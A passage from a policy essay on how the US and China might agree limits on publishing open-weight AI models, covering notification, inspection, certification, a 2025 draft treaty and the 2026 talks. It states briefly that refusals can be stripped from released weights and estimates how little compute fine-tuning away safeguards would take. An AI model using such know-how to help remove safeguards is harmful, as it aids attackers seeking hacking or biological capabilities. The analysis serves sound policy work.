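The mildest duty would be to notify the other government before publishing a model above the limit. Both countries could build on measures they have already adopted or drafted. The American order encourages developers to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and China's draft export rules would make developers file paperwork before publishing restricted technology. Neither measure requires anyone to notify the other country.

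A month's notice wouldn't help most defenders much. If defenders need three months on average to protect their systems, about 28 percent of them will finish within a month. A six-month delay would raise that to 86 percent. If they need a year on average, the figures are 8 and 39 percent. These estimates assume that defenders can start work at once, which means somebody has to give them a model as good as the one they are preparing for.

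An agreement could instead require the developer to change the model, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This would let Chinese companies keep publishing weights. Testers would need to fine-tune the changed model to see how easily an attacker could restore the skill. They shouldn't count refusals as a safeguard, since anyone with the weights can remove them.

Withholding the weights altogether makes most sense for biology, where defences may take years. In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and to add ways of verifying them later (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Governments could easily sign such a ban, but it would do little about a terrorist who downloads a model unless they also limited what developers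 publish.

### What inspection can verify

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argue in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually promising subject for an agreement between two governments that distrust each other. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, without special access and without having to trust the developer. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a serious incident would probably turn the public in both countries against those models.

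Loke and Casper add that both countries have already started testing models. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the US, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would start with a working group of technical and policy experts and leave any treaty for later. If the group did well, it could write shared standards and eventually propose which capabilities no developer should release.

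Open models are easier to check than closed ones. Testers in the United States, China and Japan all ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got scores within nine percentage points of each other. Nobody outside Anthropic could test Mythos 5 in this way without the company's permission.

But this kind of inspection comes after release. Arms inspectors can demand that a forbidden missile be destroyed, but researchers who find that a published model can help design a pathogen can only warn people, and attackers can learn from the warning which model to download. Testers can also miss a skill the model has, as the Japanese institute almost did with GLM-5.3.

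Inspection after release would still help discourage cheating on a test before release. If Z.ai certified that a model was below the limit, anyone could repeat the test after publication, and a false certificate would make the next one less believable. Researchers could also confirm that Z.ai had published the version it submitted by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. But the test before release requires access to unpublished weights, so it depends on some of the trust that Loke and Casper hope to do without.

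### Certificates and a neutral tester

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a system that could begin without a treaty. A neutral standards body would write safety tests like those proposed for the American market, and authorised auditors would run them. The United States would then require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

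The system would depend heavily on whether China imposed the same rule on its own hosting sites. Hugging Face is banned in China, so Chinese developers need other sites to reach users at home, and a model that failed the American test could still be released on those. If Beijing did impose the rule, the two countries could also put pressure on developers elsewhere. A French company whose model had failed would lose the main American and Chinese hosts. It could still share the file as a torrent, the way LLaMA spread, but amateurs would find it harder to run a very large model.

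Just Security would prefer a neutral international agency whose results every government accepted, and would invite China to help build it. Such an agency would have less reason to favour one country's companies. But its access to unpublished models from rival companies would make it a tempting target for spies.

A testing agency that both the US and China trusted would have to include members of both camps, but Washington doesn't want anything like it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In July, China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

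MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, ask for much less. They want government experts to meet regularly and share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Each country would then act for its own reasons, taking what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" steps. Their example is a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

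Parallel steps are a good way to spread precautions that each country would take anyway. They are less useful when a government would restrict its companies only if its rival did the same. Beijing might delay a Chinese release if it knew that no American company would publish an equivalent model first, but experts who share testing methods can't promise that.

### The draft treaty of 2025

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has much stronger verification. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which the paper describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules and slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful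 than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility. Once the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, had agreed to an inspection, a country would have 24 hours to open the suspected site. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could use force.

A limit that stopped companies from training stronger models would also stop them from publishing such models. Weights that are already public are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the training limit by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. They concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models. The draft would instead cap any further training of existing models at 10²³ operations.

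That cap might prevent large improvements, but it wouldn't protect the safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8, which has 95 billion active parameters, on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which the draft requires monitoring. An attacker could also run the strongest models of 2026 without breaking the chip limit. The draft's formula counts the two servers needed to run Kimi K3 as 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored. Lowering the limit would be difficult, since Scher and colleagues think governments may struggle to find groups of fewer than 100 chips.

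The draft is more helpful on third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. To make the joint pause last longer, members would refuse in most cases to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. A pact on open weights could use the same pressure, because developers need chips to train the models they publish. This would work less well on a country that already had plenty of chips when the pact began.

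Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, and the actual talks are at roughly that stage.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, who turned the discussion to politics and trade. Asia Society thinks the American team also lacked the necessary expertise. The channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

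President Trump revived the idea at a summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. American media reported beforehand that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda, but neither government confirmed it. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

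Bessent's aim, taken literally, rules out publishing the strongest models, because terrorists can download them as easily as anyone else. No published commitment went that far. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Two months later, MacCarthy and Schonander were still arguing over what it should discuss.

The first round of talks took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi were less clear in public. On the day of their summit, according to Roytburg, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under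 human control.

This time both governments put something in writing, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which appeared on 26 September. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

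The texts are vague about the channel. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as one page long and light on details. None of the reported AI commitments covers open weights.

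The governments could still use the channel for open weights if they agreed to report planned releases as well as accidents. For example, Washington could then have received a warning two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. This change would be a small extension of the September agreement and wouldn't require either country to stop a release.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was Xi's position, not a joint commitment. The article mentions neither open weights nor the round of talks due that month.

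Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua reported only a general statement about human control, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even if both armies followed it perfectly, it would not limit which models Chinese companies could publish.

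### Safety rules as trade weapons

The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Beijing has good reason to wonder whether an American safety test would be another way to hold back its companies. Loke and Casper warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

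The suspicion would be easier to answer if American open models had to pass the same tests as Chinese ones and a developer that failed could ask for a second opinion from a laboratory both countries had approved. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip controls out of the safety talks. This would stop either side from making cooperation on safety conditional on trade concessions, but Washington would have less to offer, since looser chip controls are among the things Xi most wants.

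### What China would give up

Washington needs to offer Beijing something in return for a limit on open release, because the limit would hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best models closed. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict open models as a back-door attempt to make Chinese industry less competitive. They favor talks on how to make open models more secure, without pressing China to change its policy of openness.

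China would give up less under a narrow limit. Under the ExploitBench threshold described earlier, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have come out as planned, and only GLM-5.3 would have been in doubt. The United States could also accept obligations on closed models, such as telling Beijing before an American company launches another system like Mythos.

A bolder exchange would give Chinese banks and hospitals early access to American models for defence while Chinese developers delayed comparable open releases. Defenders in both countries would get a head start. But Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. American companies would also worry that someone might use the access to distill their models.

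### Copies that already exist

No agreement can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so one could only keep attackers from getting better models. In hacking, it could still keep them from getting models that can carry out long attacks on well-defended networks. An agreement may be able to prevent more in biology than in hacking.

Each new open-weight release reduces what an agreement could prevent. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build even a flexible set of technical and political channels. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed models in hacking, by then anyone will be able to download one that hacks better than today's best closed models.
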